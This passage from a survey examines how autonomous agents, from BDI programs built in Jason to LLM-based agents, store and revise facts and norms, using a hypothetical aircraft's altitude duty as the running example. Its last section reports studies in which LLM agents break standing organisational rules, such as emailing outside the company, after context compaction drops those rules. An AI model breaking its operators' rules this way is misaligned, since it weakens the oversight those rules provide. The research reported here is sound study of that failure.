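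The two forms also lead to different planning. Oldenburg and Tan's agents pursue their own rewards but count a penalty for every step that breaks a prohibition. When an obligation arises, they switch to a second mode, in which they plan to reach the required condition and stop once they reach it. The first mode suits the altitude duty better, since U has to meet the 5,000-foot requirement while it travels to its destination.

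The equivalence is disputable when a gust moves U. In the framework, an agent breaks a prohibition only if it takes one of the listed actions and that action produces the forbidden condition. So if a gust pushes U down to 4,850 feet, U hasn't broken a ban on descending, even though it has failed to stay at 5,000. The designer should define the ban by U's altitude rather than its actions.

### Three entries about 5,000 feet

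U could have three entries with the same number in them:

```
altitude(5000)[source(percept)].
obliged(u, maintain, altitude(5000), new_clearance)[source(controller)].
intends(u, maintain, altitude(5000))[source(self)].
```

The third is here for comparison, since a BDI program normally keeps it among the agent's goals and intentions. Different events change each entry:

| Event | Altitude | Duty | Intention |
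|---|---|---|---|
| A gust pushes U down | Changes | Stays | Stays |
| The controller clears U to 7,000 feet | Stays until U climbs | Changes | Should change |
| U decides to descend to avoid another aircraft | Stays until U descends | Stays | Changes |

If the program stored only `altitude(5000)`, U would lose its record of the duty as soon as a gust pushed it down to 4,850 feet. Nothing in the belief base would then distinguish this drop from a descent the controller had approved.

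A programmer might try to preserve the number by giving the entry the source `self`, which protects it from the update step. U would then believe it is at both 5,000 and 4,850 feet, and a plan that queries the altitude would get whichever entry Jason finds first.

Storing only the intention works until U drops it. If U drops the intention when it descends to avoid another aircraft, it no longer has any record that it should return to 5,000 feet or tell the controller why it left.

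### An altimeter that reads 80 feet too high

Suppose the duty requires U to stay within 100 feet of 5,000 feet, and U's altimeter always reads 80 feet too high. U checks whether it is meeting the duty by comparing the reading with the limits of 4,900 and 5,100 feet.

| True altitude | Reading | U believes that it | In fact, it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,850 | 4,930 | complies | violates its duty |
| 4,950 | 5,030 | complies | complies |
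| 5,050 | 5,130 | violates its duty | complies |

Between 4,820 and 4,900 feet, U violates its duty while believing it complies. Between 5,020 and 5,100 feet, it records violations that have not happened. The pilot Merrell also believed he was complying when he climbed, but he was wrong about which instruction applied to him. U is right about its duty and wrong only about its altitude, so reading the instruction back to the controller would not reveal the error.

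If the designer knows the altimeter can be wrong by up to 80 feet in either direction, U can keep the *reading* within 20 feet of 5,000. The true altitude then stays within 20 + 80 = 100 feet of 5,000. This does not work if the error can exceed the tolerance.

Reading the altimeter too rarely uses up more of the margin. Suppose U reads it every four seconds and can climb or sink at 10 feet per second. Between two identical readings, U can sink for two seconds and climb for two, straying 20 feet without noticing. Added to the 80-foot error, this uses up the whole tolerance. Reading the altimeter too rarely is also worse than reading the clock too rarely, because a short lapse in altitude may be over by the next reading and go undetected, while a missed deadline is still missed when U next checks the clock.

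### Commitments that survive a lapse

After the gust, the statement "U is at 5,000 feet at every moment until the clearance" is false, and nothing U does later can make it true. If the duty required only this, U would have no reason to climb back.

Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2021), in *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems*, make a similar objection to earlier work that treated a promise to maintain *p* as a promise to achieve "always *p*". Someone who has promised to keep a lawn green still has to revive it after it turns brown. On their definition, maintaining a condition means preventing it from becoming false or, if it does become false, restoring it. They write such a commitment as

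S(*x*, *y*, *l*, *m*, *d*)

Here the debtor *x* commits to the creditor *y* that, once *l* is true, it will maintain *m* until *d*. Suppose the controller tells U to maintain 5,000 feet after passing ALPHA, and U answers WILCO. The commitment is S(*u*, *controller*, *passed ALPHA*, *at 5,000*, *new clearance*), and it goes through the following states:

1. It is conditional until U passes ALPHA.
2. It is then "detached", which means that U has to maintain the altitude.
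3. It moves to a state called "sustain" if U believes that it has left 5,000 feet, or predicts that it will do so unless it acts.
4. It returns to "detached" once U has dealt with the problem.
5. It is satisfied when the new clearance arrives.

The prediction in the third state lets U act before a lapse. If U is at 4,950 feet and sinking at 5 feet per second, it will leave the permitted range in ten seconds, so it can begin correcting its altitude now. The designer has to supply the prediction method. The life cycle also has a state for violated commitments, but a commitment does not enter that state because of a lapse that the debtor repairs.

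Telang and colleagues use two sets of rules. Life-cycle rules are mandatory and move goals and commitments between states when beliefs change. Practical rules describe actions that a rational agent may choose. One practical rule lets an agent with a detached commitment adopt a maintenance goal, and another lets it adopt an achievement goal to restore the maintained condition after a lapse.

The main example concerns an airline and an engine manufacturer. The airline commits to pay if the manufacturer commits to keep an engine running until the contract expires. The manufacturer makes this commitment and adopts a maintenance goal, and the airline pays. When the engine fails, the commitment moves to "sustain", and the manufacturer adopts the goal of repairing the engine. After the repair, the commitment is detached again, and the manufacturer continues maintaining the engine.

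The goal and the commitment both end when the contract expires. U could likewise tie its goal of holding 5,000 feet to the new clearance. If the parties cancel a commitment early, another practical rule drops the goals that support it, unless some other commitment needs them.

Telang and colleagues call an agent's goals and commitments coherent when they fit together, for example when each commitment has the goals needed to keep it. They prove that an incoherent state is always followed by a coherent one, and that no commitment stays in "sustain" forever. They also prove that agents in a group create only the goals and commitments they need to maintain a condition.

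These results assume that all agents act on their goals and commitments, that no maintenance goal waits forever for a response, and that no goal or commitment cycles endlessly between states. These are strong assumptions, and the second already comes close to guaranteeing that no commitment stays in "sustain" forever. The model also does not represent the physical actions that would restore a condition, and it has no explicit time, so the proof would still apply if U spent ten minutes at 4,000 feet before returning.

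The theory also assumes that both parties agree on a commitment's state. With the faulty altimeter, U would consider the commitment detached at 4,850 feet, while a controller with an accurate measurement would see that U needed to correct its altitude.

For an aircraft, the designer should combine the strict definition with the duty to repair. One way is to treat the maintenance obligation as a separate duty for each moment. A lapse from *t* = 420 to *t* = 450 violates the duties for those 30 seconds, but leaves U with a duty to be at 5,000 feet at *t* = 451. Two plans can keep the record:

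```
outside(H, A) :- H < A-100 | H > A+100.

+altitude(H) : obliged(u, maintain, altitude(A), E) & outside(H, A)
               & clock(T) & not lapse(A, T0)
    <- +lapse(A, T); !return_to(A).

+altitude(H) : lapse(A, T1) & not outside(H, A) & clock(T2)
    <- -lapse(A, T1); +lapsed(A, T1, T2).
```

The vertical bar in the rule means "or". Both plans leave the duty in place. The first records when the lapse began and gives U the goal of returning to the required altitude, and the second stores the whole interval of the lapse once U is back.

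### The altitude after a radio failure

So far, the controller has given U an altitude to maintain. If U's radio fails while it is flying in cloud, U has to calculate the altitude itself. US rules require the highest of the assigned, minimum and expected altitudes. Under the eCFR text, this requirement applies to "the route segment being flown", so the required altitude can change along the route.

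An expected altitude applies only from the time or point the controller named, according to an explanatory note in the FAA's *Two-way Radio Communications Failure* (2015). If the radio fails after that time or point, the expected altitude does not apply at all. In a worked example from the same manual, a pilot is flying a route through five points, A to E, at an assigned altitude of 6,000 feet. The pilot has been told to expect 8,000 feet at B, and the radio fails before B. The last column of the table applies the rule to a failure just after B.

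| Segment | Minimum | Required if the radio fails before B | Required if it fails just after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 5,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| B to C | 5,000 | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| C to D | 11,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| D to E | 7,000 | 8,000 | 7,000 |

In Jason, U could derive the duty like this:

```
obliged(u, maintain, altitude(H), end_of(S)) :-
    radio_failed & in_cloud & segment(S) & assigned(A) &
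    minimum(S, M) & expected(S, X) & .max([A, M, X], H).
```

The last condition sets H to the highest of the three numbers, and X is 0 where no expected altitude applies. When U passes B, `segment(S)` changes and U derives a different duty without a new instruction. U also has to set aside the stored entry for the last assigned altitude, or it would have duties to be at both 6,000 and 8,000 feet between B and C.

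U can know this rule and still get its duty wrong if it has a false belief about a fact the rule depends on. If its database gives the minimum from C to D as 9,000 feet instead of 11,000, U derives a duty to fly at 9,000. If its receiver fails before B and U doesn't notice until after B, U concludes that it must fly at 6,000 feet when the rule requires 8,000.

The assigned altitude in the rule does depend on what U has heard, because it is the altitude in the last clearance U received. If the controller clears U to 10,000 feet after U's radio has failed, the assigned altitude is still 6,000 feet.

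Errors in the calculation matter because, according to the current edition of the FAA's *Two-way Radio Communications Failure*, controllers handle traffic on the basis that the pilot is following the rule. The pilot should signal the failure by setting the transponder, which answers radar signals, to code 7600. The pilot may deviate from the rule in an emergency, so the controller cannot know for certain where the aircraft will be, even if the calculation is correct.

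### Checking an aircraft agent

Webster and colleagues used a model checker called Agent JPF on the Executive, their simulated aircraft's agent. Agent JPF runs the agent's actual code instead of a separate model of it.

Seven of the 23 properties come from the British Rules of the Air, and 14 come from interviews with experts about airmanship, the good practice that pilots follow without a written rule. Another restates the rule about keeping 500 feet away from people, vehicles and structures, and the last concerns how the agent handles beliefs about fuel.

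Webster and colleagues formalise the rule about turning right when two aircraft approach head-on as

□(B(exec, intruderAircraft) → ◇B(exec, flightPhase(emergencyAvoid)))

The symbol ◇ means "eventually", so the formula means that whenever the Executive believes that there is an intruder, it will eventually believe that it has entered its emergency avoidance phase. The formula does not mention a right turn, because Webster and colleagues assume that the route planner will choose one. They use the same formula for two other rules about avoiding collisions. The formula sets no time limit, so an agent that responded too late would still satisfy it. An agent whose sensor missed the intruder would also satisfy it, because it would never believe that there was an intruder.

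The restated 500-foot rule is closer to U's altitude duty:

□¬B(exec, separationUnsafe)

The Executive must never believe that its separation is unsafe. This requirement alone is a poor test, because an agent with no sensors would pass it. Webster and colleagues therefore built a simple model of the airspace that adds the belief exactly when the intruder is less than 500 feet away. In that model, the intruder is at a safe distance whenever the Executive lacks the belief.

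This property held for every sensor range checked, from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre. At the longest range, the aircraft passed the intruder at 1,129 feet in the model but at 820 feet in a more detailed flight simulator. Part of the difference arose because the model let the aircraft turn instantly. With a realistic turning rate, the passing distance in the model fell to 929 feet, still 109 more than in the simulator. All these distances are safe, but a similar error could hide a violation if the margin were smaller. The model also kept both aircraft at a constant altitude, so it could not have tested a duty like U's.

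The same gap appears if the designer writes U's duty as a property to check:

- *cleared* releases *within 100 feet of 5,000*
- B(*cleared*) releases B(*within 100 feet of 5,000*)

With the faulty altimeter, U can fly at 4,850 feet, violating the first formula, and still satisfy the second. Webster and colleagues assume throughout that the sensors are accurate and that the planner and flight controls work. In a keynote paper, Louise Dennis explains that the checker can establish that an agent will try to stop if it believes there is an obstacle, but the proof does not cover the sensing that produces the belief or the physical result of the command.

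Checking beliefs is still useful for finding errors in how an agent handles them. The fuel property requires the Executive to delete every fuel reading eventually, and the Executive's first version failed the check. It received a reading at three points in the flight but deleted it at only two, so it could hold two different beliefs about its fuel level at once, as U could about its altitude. Test flights in the simulator had missed the fault because the aircraft always had plenty of fuel. After the programmers added the missing deletion, the checker took almost two hours to confirm that the property held.

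### Later work with the same tools

Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, proposed using Gwendolen and the same checker for robots that explain their decisions. In their example, a rover must keep a set distance from drums of nuclear waste. When an inspector asks why it can't go to a point near a drum, the agent tries out the instruction internally and reports which rule blocks it. U could answer a similar question about descending to 4,000 feet if it stored its altitude duty and the duty's source.

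Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, applied the tools to a real robot for inspecting nuclear sites. Their agent watches over the robot's ordinary navigation software and can stop the robot. The original requirement was a maintenance duty, to keep a safe distance from obstacles, but it changed on its way to the checker:

1. The robot shall maintain a safe distance from obstacles.
2. If the robot detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres, it must stop immediately.
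3. If the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped.

"Immediately" became "eventually" because the checker cannot handle explicit times, a limitation that Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge. The agent's only plan sends the stop command and then adds the belief `stopped`. The agent would therefore add the belief even if the brakes failed, and the third statement would still be true.

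Benjumea and colleagues also used a different tool to prove that a model of the software between the agent and the wheels replaces every movement command with a zero-speed command once the agent requests a stop. In laboratory tests, they moved obstacles into the robot's path, and it stopped every time. They point out that stopping may not be safe if the robot is next to a hazard. The problem is more serious for an aircraft, since U cannot stop in the air if it fails to maintain its altitude.

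Simulation and runtime monitoring are other ways to address the gap between an agent's beliefs and the world. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) tests agents in simulation, where a tester can compare what an agent believes with what is true. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) covers monitors, which are small programs that check an aircraft's data during flight, and includes some from experimental flights. One monitor for unmanned aircraft uses the positions and velocities of two aircraft to determine whether they are converging both horizontally and vertically. Such a monitor could check U's altitude without relying on the agent's beliefs, but it would need its own altimeter to detect the 80-foot error.

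## Revising norms that are held as beliefs

The duty to maintain 5,000 feet ends when the controller clears U to another altitude. U then has to update its belief base, just as it does when its altitude changes. If one procedure can make both updates, designers have one less reason to store norms separately from facts.

### Expansion, contraction and revision

Logicians call the standard theory of such changes AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three operations on a belief set *K*:

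- Expansion, *K* + *p*, adds *p* and everything that then follows, and removes nothing.
- Contraction, *K* ÷ *p*, removes *p* and enough other beliefs that *p* no longer follows.
- Revision, *K* * *p*, adds *p* and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent.

Revision combines the other two. The agent first gives up the opposite of *p* and then adds *p*:

*K* * *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*

The theory comes partly from the study of law. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier worked on changes to legal codes and distinguished three kinds, which Tamargo, Martinez and colleagues (2019) list in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Temporalised Belief Revision in the Law*. A legislator can add a norm, amend the code by adding a norm and rejecting those that conflict with it, or remove a norm together with whatever implies it. These changes match expansion, revision and contraction, respectively.

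AGM's belief sets contain everything that follows from them, which causes a problem for both facts and norms. Under one of its postulates, Recovery, if an agent gives up a belief and then regains it, it must also regain everything else it lost. Suppose U believes that it must report ALPHA and that it must report BRAVO. It learns that both entries came from an outdated chart, so it gives up even the weaker belief that it must report ALPHA or must report BRAVO. The controller then tells U that it must report one of the two and will hear later which. Under Recovery, U gets both duties back, because its belief set still contains the sentence "if U must report ALPHA or must report BRAVO, it must report ALPHA", and a matching one for BRAVO. The encyclopedia gives a similar example about whether Cleopatra had a son, a daughter or both.

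A belief base avoids this because the idle sentences were never stored in it. It is also the only practical choice for a program. Almeida and Casals (2026) point out in *From Doyle to AGM* that exact AGM revision is, in the worst case, too slow for large applications.

### Two readings and two instructions

Suppose U has two altimeters, and at *t* = 500 one reads 5,000 feet and the other 5,200. Suppose instead that the controller told U at *t* = 100 to maintain 5,000 feet and tells it at *t* = 500 to climb to 6,000.

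At least one altimeter is wrong, since U has only one altitude, so U should work out which is more reliable and reject the other's reading. But neither instruction is a mistake. According to the FAA's *Section 4. ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation*, the last clearance takes precedence over the previous one, so U was right to believe until *t* = 500 that it had to hold 5,000 feet.

Facts can go out of date too. If U climbed, the same altimeter could correctly read 5,000 feet at *t* = 400 and 5,200 at *t* = 500. AGM has no explicit representation of time, so for both facts and norms it fails to distinguish an entry that was always false from one that used to be true. Unlike the altimeter, which only reports U's altitude, the controller changes U's duty by speaking.

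That difference affects another postulate, Success, which requires the agent to accept whatever new information it receives. Tamargo and colleagues consider this reasonable for enacting norms but not for forming beliefs. If an altimeter jumps from 5,000 to 52,000 feet, U should ignore it, whereas a valid clearance to 6,000 feet binds U however surprising it is. But Success suits the controller's list of instructions better than U's beliefs about that list. If U hears "climb to 60,000", it has probably misheard and should ask before changing any entry. The FAA manual also states that a clearance does not authorise a pilot to break a regulation, so the latest instruction does not override everything else.

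AGM revision also removes a belief only if it contradicts the new one, but a new norm can replace an old one without contradicting it. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) calls a change a relaxation if it allows more behaviour than before and a strengthening if it allows less. Suppose the controller relaxes U's reporting duty by moving the deadline from *t* = 360 to *t* = 390. A report by 360 is also a report by 390, so the two duties are compatible. If U revised its beliefs by adding the new duty, it would keep the old one and still have to report by 360, so it has to contract its beliefs first to remove the old duty.

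Suppose the controller clears U to climb to 6,000 feet and to cross BRAVO at or below 5,500 feet on the way. Under the FAA's rules, if the controller later restates the 6,000 feet without mentioning BRAVO, that cancels the restriction. In AGM, revising by something the agent already believes changes nothing, so U would still believe the restriction applies.

A designer can solve these problems by storing what the controller did and deriving the duty from it:

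```
obliged(u, maintain, altitude(A), new_clearance) :-
    cleared(A, T) & not (cleared(B, S) & S > T).
```

The rule requires U to hold the altitude in its latest clearance. Once U adds `cleared(6000, 500)` alongside `cleared(5000, 100)`, it can no longer derive the duty to hold 5,000 feet, although both entries remain true. If U finds out that it misheard a clearance, it corrects that entry as it would any other false belief.

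One procedure can then revise both facts and norms, because every change to the stored entries changes a belief about what has happened. The designer still has to specify how norms replace each other in the domain, including unusual cases such as the cancelled restriction. U also needs a plan that responds to `+cleared(...)`, because a derived duty raises no event.

### Four ways to lose a norm

Suppose that U missed its deadline for reporting ALPHA and recorded a violation at *t* = 361. At *t* = 500, the reporting norm disappears from the rules that U should follow. This could happen in four ways:

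1. U learns that the norm never existed. Its database contained a draft that the regulator had not issued.
2. The regulator repeals the norm from now on.
3. A court annuls the norm from the start because the regulator had no power to issue it.
4. The norm expires, because it was to apply only until *t* = 500.

| Change | Was U right at *t* = 400 to believe it had violated a duty? | Does the violation still count at *t* = 600? | What brings the change about |
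|---|---|---|---|
| Never existed | No | No | New information |
| Repeal | Yes | Yes | An act of the regulator |
| Annulment | Yes | No | An act of the court |
| Expiry | Yes | Yes | The passing of time |

Only the first change corrects a mistake U made. A program that simply deleted the norm would treat all four changes alike. If it also deleted the violation, it would clear U's record even if the norm had only been repealed. If it kept the violation, U's record would still show a violation of a norm that the court had annulled.

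Tamargo, Martinez and colleagues (2021), in *Time, Defeasible Logic and Belief Revision*, show why the difference between repeal and annulment matters. An Italian law of July 2008 suspended criminal proceedings against the prime minister and other senior officials while they were in office. Under the penal code, suspending proceedings also suspends the limitation period, after which a crime can no longer be prosecuted. In their hypothetical case, a prime minister is accused in 2007 of having taken bribes at the beginning of 2006, and the 2008 law is repealed or annulled on 1 January 2011. If parliament repeals it, the suspension still counts for the time the law was in force, so only two and a half years of the limitation period have passed. If the constitutional court annuls it, the limitation period is treated as never having been suspended, so five years have passed.

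### Cutting the dates of a norm

Tamargo and colleagues (2019) add time to belief revision by attaching an interval to each entry. Two opposite entries conflict only if their intervals overlap. For example, a city first requires all taxis licensed since 2015 to be yellow, and later requires those licensed from 2018 on to be black. The yellow rule can stay, but it now covers only licences from 2015 to 2017.

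Their revision operator makes this kind of change automatically. Suppose U has a duty to hold 5,000 feet from *t* = 100 onwards, written *hold*<sup>[100, ∞]</sup>, and the new clearance ends that duty at *t* = 500. U then has to add ¬*hold*<sup>[500, ∞]</sup>, and the operator does the following:

1. It finds every minimal set of entries that yields *hold* at some time from 500 onwards.
2. From each set it selects the entries that state *hold* directly and the rules that have *hold* as their conclusion.
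3. It cuts the period from 500 onwards out of the selected entries, and deletes an entry if nothing is left.
4. It adds the new entry.

The result contains *hold*<sup>[100, 499]</sup> and ¬*hold*<sup>[500, ∞]</sup>. U can still work out that a descent at *t* = 420 violated its duty, which it could not do if it had deleted the old entry.

Step 2 does not change the premises of rules. In another example, people who were unemployed from 1980 to 1983 are exempt from a tax from 1984 to 1986, and a new government revokes the exemption for 1985 and 1986. The operator shortens the exemption to 1984 and keeps the record of who was unemployed. This is right for legislation, because a government can change a tax rule but not anybody's employment history. It is less suitable for facts. Suppose U infers from being over ALPHA that it is at a reporting point, and then learns that it is not at one. U is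 probably wrong about being over ALPHA, but the operator would keep that belief and suspend the rule. A designer who used one operator for both norms and facts would have to let it choose what to revise differently for each.

Removing a period from the middle of an interval also causes problems. If the controller needs 5,000 feet for other traffic from *t* = 500 to *t* = 600 and sends U to 6,000, the operator leaves U with a duty to hold 5,000 before and after that period, so U would descend on its own at *t* = 601. Under the FAA's rule, the new clearance replaces the old one, and U must stay at 6,000 until it receives another.

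A real law can have more dates than a single interval can record. Italy enacted its 2018 budget law on 23 December 2017 and put it into force on 1 January 2018. One paragraph applied only from 2019, while some of the tax effects applied retroactively from December 2017. *An approach to temporalised legal revision through addition of literals*, a follow-up by Moguillansky, Martinez and colleagues (2024), therefore distinguishes the time when a norm is in force from the time when it produces effects.

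Annulment needs another date. After a court annuls the reporting norm, U should believe that it had no duty at *t* = 361, but it should also be able to explain why it recorded a violation then. The logic in Tamargo and colleagues' 2021 paper treats a legal system as a series of versions, each with its own timeline. A norm then has one date for when it is in force and another for the version being consulted. Repealing the Italian law in 2011 changes the 2011 version from 2011 onwards, whereas annulling it changes that version from 2008 onwards and leaves the 2008 version as it was. U could do the same by labelling its entries about norms with the time it recorded them.

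In the logic of versions, a duty that a norm has already produced can survive the norm's repeal but not its annulment. Suppose U passes ALPHA at *t* = 300 and the regulator repeals the reporting norm at *t* = 330. U may still owe the report, but would not if the regulator had annulled the norm. In Jason, the outcome depends on how the programmer stored the duty. A duty that U derives from a rule disappears as soon as U deletes the rule, even if the norm was only repealed, but if a plan has copied the duty into the belief base, it stays there even after an annulment.

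### Karli's later statements

Controllers and legislators usually make clear what they are replacing, but people talking to an assistant often don't. SocialBot, the dialogue agent that Olson and colleagues built, deletes nothing. It stores all of a user's statements with their times and works out from them what the user currently permits. A statement that an act is obligatory or optional counts as a permission. When a permission and a prohibition both cover an act, SocialBot compares their scope:

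- If the prohibition covers everything that the permission covers, the later of the two wins.
- If the prohibition is narrower than the permission, or only overlaps with it, the prohibition wins wherever both apply, whichever came first.

Karli did not want her medical records shared, but she made exceptions for her husband and then for her children. The table shows whether SocialBot's rules allow an answer after each of her statements. The fourth row shows whether they would allow one if she later repeated her first statement.

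| Karli's latest statement | Her husband asks about her prescriptions | Her children ask about her health conditions | Her mother asks about her prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not share my medical records | No | No | No |
| You may tell my husband my prescriptions | Yes | No | No |
| You must share my health conditions with my children | Yes | Yes | No |
| Do not share my medical records | No | No | No |

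The fourth statement cancels both exceptions because it is later and covers everything they cover. An air traffic controller who restates an altitude cancels earlier restrictions in much the same way, but pilots know that convention. Karli may only have been reminding the assistant of her general wish. Under a legal maxim for such cases, a later general law does not repeal an earlier specific one, so both exceptions would stand.

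A narrow prohibition, by contrast, is hard to remove by accident. If Karli says "Do not tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking" and a year later says "You may share my medical records", the agent still won't tell her husband about her prescriptions unless she specifically permits it. The rules thus favour withholding information, which is the safer error with medical records.

They also give Karli no way to withdraw a statement without making the opposite one. Suppose she has allowed SocialBot to tell her husband about her prescriptions and now wants to withdraw that permission. If she forbids SocialBot to tell him, the ban will survive a later general permission, whereas if she could just withdraw the earlier permission, the later one would cover her husband too. AGM treats withdrawing a permission as a contraction and forbidding the act as a revision.

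The designer chooses either "forbidden unless permitted" or "permitted unless forbidden" as the default for acts that no statement covers. If Karli has never mentioned her records, her mother gets an answer about them only under the second default. Olson and colleagues recommend the first for sensitive acts and the second for simple ones such as walking or sitting. An aircraft needs both, because it must not taxi without a clearance but can switch fuel tanks without one.

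The team tested SocialBot with the first default on 1,536 dialogues, which covered every type of conflict between two statements. In each dialogue, one user states two preferences and two norms, and a second user then asks about the preferences. In one dialogue, Plato likes juice and soda. He says "Do not share my preferences about drinks with Socrates" and then "You may share my preferences about juice". When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the correct reply is "I can't say". Both statements apply to telling Socrates about juice, so the prohibition takes precedence even though it came first.

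Olson and colleagues compare SocialBot's perfect score with random choice among five possible replies, a very weak baseline for a program that follows fixed rules. Each dialogue also had only two norms, so the test did not include sequences as long as Karli's.

SocialBot treats "must" and "may" alike because its norms never start a plan. If Karli changed "You must share my health conditions with my children" to "You may", SocialBot would behave the same way. For U, a change from "must" to "may" is one of the most important revisions. When a controller waives the report on ALPHA, the report becomes optional, and U's radio call depends on U noticing that change.

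### When agents disagree

SocialBot follows one person's norms at a time and cannot weigh several people's wishes against each other. Vehicles that share a road or an airspace often have to settle disagreements. *Justification Based Reasoning in Dynamic Conflict Resolution* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019) proposes a procedure for two cars. Car A is approaching an obstacle in its lane, and car B is coming up from behind in the lane to the left. A's radar indicates that B is fast, but A's lidar, which measures distance with laser light, indicates that B is slow.

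A records the source of each piece of evidence and groups compatible pieces together. Each group represents a set of situations that A considers possible. A then looks for a strategy that achieves its goals in all of these situations. If A is in no hurry, it can wait behind the obstacle until B has passed, without having to find out which sensor was right.

U could deal with its two altimeters in the same way. Suppose one is exact, but U does not know which, and U must stay within 100 feet of 5,000. If U descends by 100 feet, the altimeters read 4,900 and 5,100, and U complies whichever is right. But if U has heard both "maintain 5,000" and "climb to 6,000" and lost track of which came last, this approach fails, because flying at 5,500 would violate whichever instruction is in force.

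If A has no such strategy, the cars go through up to four steps, each of which requires more cooperation and leaves them less privacy:

1. They share observations. B tells A that it is fast, and if A trusts B more than its own sensors, it rules out the situations in which B is slow.
2. They share plans. B might still brake, so A asks, and B answers that it will not.
3. They share goals. If B has not revealed its plans, A can ask it to adopt A's goal that B should stay fast.
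4. They negotiate which goals to give up.

In the first step, evidence is enough to settle a dispute about facts. By the fourth step, the cars may agree on all the facts and still be unable to achieve all their goals together. In the example, both want to avoid a collision, B wants to drive fast, and A wants to drive fast and change lanes immediately. They agree to avoid the collision and let B keep its speed because B is in the fast lane. That reason is close to a traffic rule, and Damm and colleagues accept that the weights behind such decisions have to reflect ethics and law.

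The procedure deals with goals, which the cars are free to trade, but agents can't trade duties by agreement alone. If U and another aircraft agreed by radio to swap altitudes, their old clearances would still apply and both would violate them by swapping, because only the controller could make the exchange valid.

U and the controller can disagree about three things. If they disagree about U's altitude, another measurement can settle it. If they disagree about which altitude the controller assigned, a recording of the radio call can settle it, because whether the controller gave an instruction is a matter of fact. But if they agree on both points and U has reason to think that 5,000 feet is the wrong altitude for it, no measurement or recording will resolve the disagreement.

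In the third case, the FAA manual requires a pilot to request an amended clearance if the original would break a rule or endanger the aircraft. The pilot may also request one for lesser reasons, such as having information that makes another course more practical. Controllers cannot stop to explain their decisions on the radio, so a pilot who wants an explanation has to write or telephone later. Without an amended clearance, the pilot may deviate only in an emergency or in response to an alert from the aircraft's collision avoidance system, and in either case must tell the controller as soon as possible.

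U's belief base can reflect this with one more entry:

```
cleared(5000, 100).
requested(altitude(4000), 520).
```

The request records that U disagrees, but U must still hold 5,000 feet until the controller answers with a new clearance.

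## Language-model agents that hold facts and norms as text

An agent built on a large language model (LLM) has no belief base like Jason's. A program sends the model a text, carries out the action that the model chooses, adds the result to the text and repeats. This text, called the context, contains the developer's instructions, users' messages, tool results and any notes from a memory file. If U worked this way, its six entries at *t* = 300 could read:

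```
You are flying at 5,000 feet. The time is 300.
You passed ALPHA at 300. ALPHA is a reporting point.
The controller told you to maintain 5,000 feet until cleared otherwise.
Report each reporting point within 60 seconds of passing it.
```

With text, the designer doesn't have to settle a vocabulary in advance, and U can store kinds of instructions that nobody foresaw. However, the distinctions that symbols marked in Jason now depend only on the wording, and a slight rewording can remove them.

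| Distinction | In Jason | In the text | A rewording that loses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact or duty | `altitude`, `obliged` | "You are flying at", "maintain" | "U is maintaining 5,000 feet" |
| Source | `source(controller)` | "The controller told you" | "U must stay at 5,000 feet" |
| When the duty ends | `new_clearance` | "until cleared otherwise" | "Maintain 5,000 feet" |
| Achieve or maintain | `achieve`, `maintain` | "report", "maintain" | "U has to be at 5,000 feet" |
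| Norm or obligation | A rule, an atom | "each reporting point" | "Report ALPHA within 60 seconds" |

The sentence "U is maintaining 5,000 feet" could record U's duty to stay at that altitude or merely describe level flight. If the model reads it as a description, U has lost its record of the duty.

The text also has no update step. When U climbs, a new line about its altitude is added but the old one remains, and the model has to work out which is current. No interpreter derives the duty to report ALPHA by *t* = 360 either, so U's text includes that duty only if the model infers it and writes it down.

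### What summaries leave out

A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so on long tasks the surrounding program replaces older parts of the context with a summary, which is called compaction. Chen (2026) measured what compaction does to standing rules in *Governance Decay*. In one scenario, an office assistant must not email anyone outside the company. It works through a long series of other tasks and then receives a request to email an outside lawyer.

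Chen ran seven models through nine scenarios of this kind. No model broke a rule whose full text was still in the context. After one compaction, the models broke rules in 30 per cent of runs overall, with rates from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. They never broke a rule that survived in the summary, but broke 38 per cent of those that didn't. GLM-5.1 did well because of the summaries it wrote. When it worked from DeepSeek-V4's summaries instead, it broke company rules in 53 per cent of runs.

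Compliance fell far more for rules specific to one organisation than for general safety norms, which models tend to follow from training even when the text no longer mentions them. U's duty to be at 5,000 feet rather than 6,000 is as arbitrary as a company's email policy, so a model would not know to follow it from training alone.

The loss also depended on where the rule was stored. Compaction did no harm to rules in the system message, which holds the developer's instructions and which the program did not summarize. For the same rules, the violation rate rose after compaction by 50 percentage points if they came from a user, 45 if they were in memory and 33 if they were in a tool's output. A controller's mid-flight instruction would probably reach U as tool output, so compaction would put it at risk.

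Chen's remedy is to pin the rules by copying them back into the context after every compaction. This reduced violations to zero and used only about 47 tokens (the word fragments that models process). When a new clearance arrived, U's program would also have to unpin the instruction to maintain 5,000 feet, or it would keep restoring a duty that had ended.

Summaries can also lose facts. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a research task in which a badly timed summary erased four facts that the agent had verified. If U loses an altitude, it can read its altimeter again, but it has no instrument for detecting a lost instruction.

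Agents can obey some norms less often as a conversation goes on, even while the text of those norms remains in the context. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models eight formatting rules, three requirements and five prohibitions. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73 per cent of trials at turn 5 and in 33 per cent at turn 16, but always included a required incident number. Two of the other three models with comparable data showed the same pattern, while Gemma 4 31B obeyed nearly all the rules throughout.

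This may be because each required number stays in the conversation as a reminder, while obeying a ban leaves no reminder. If the pattern extends beyond formatting, "maintain 5,000 feet" might remain effective longer in U's context than "do not leave 5,000 feet", although both require the same thing.

### NormGym: norms that nobody states

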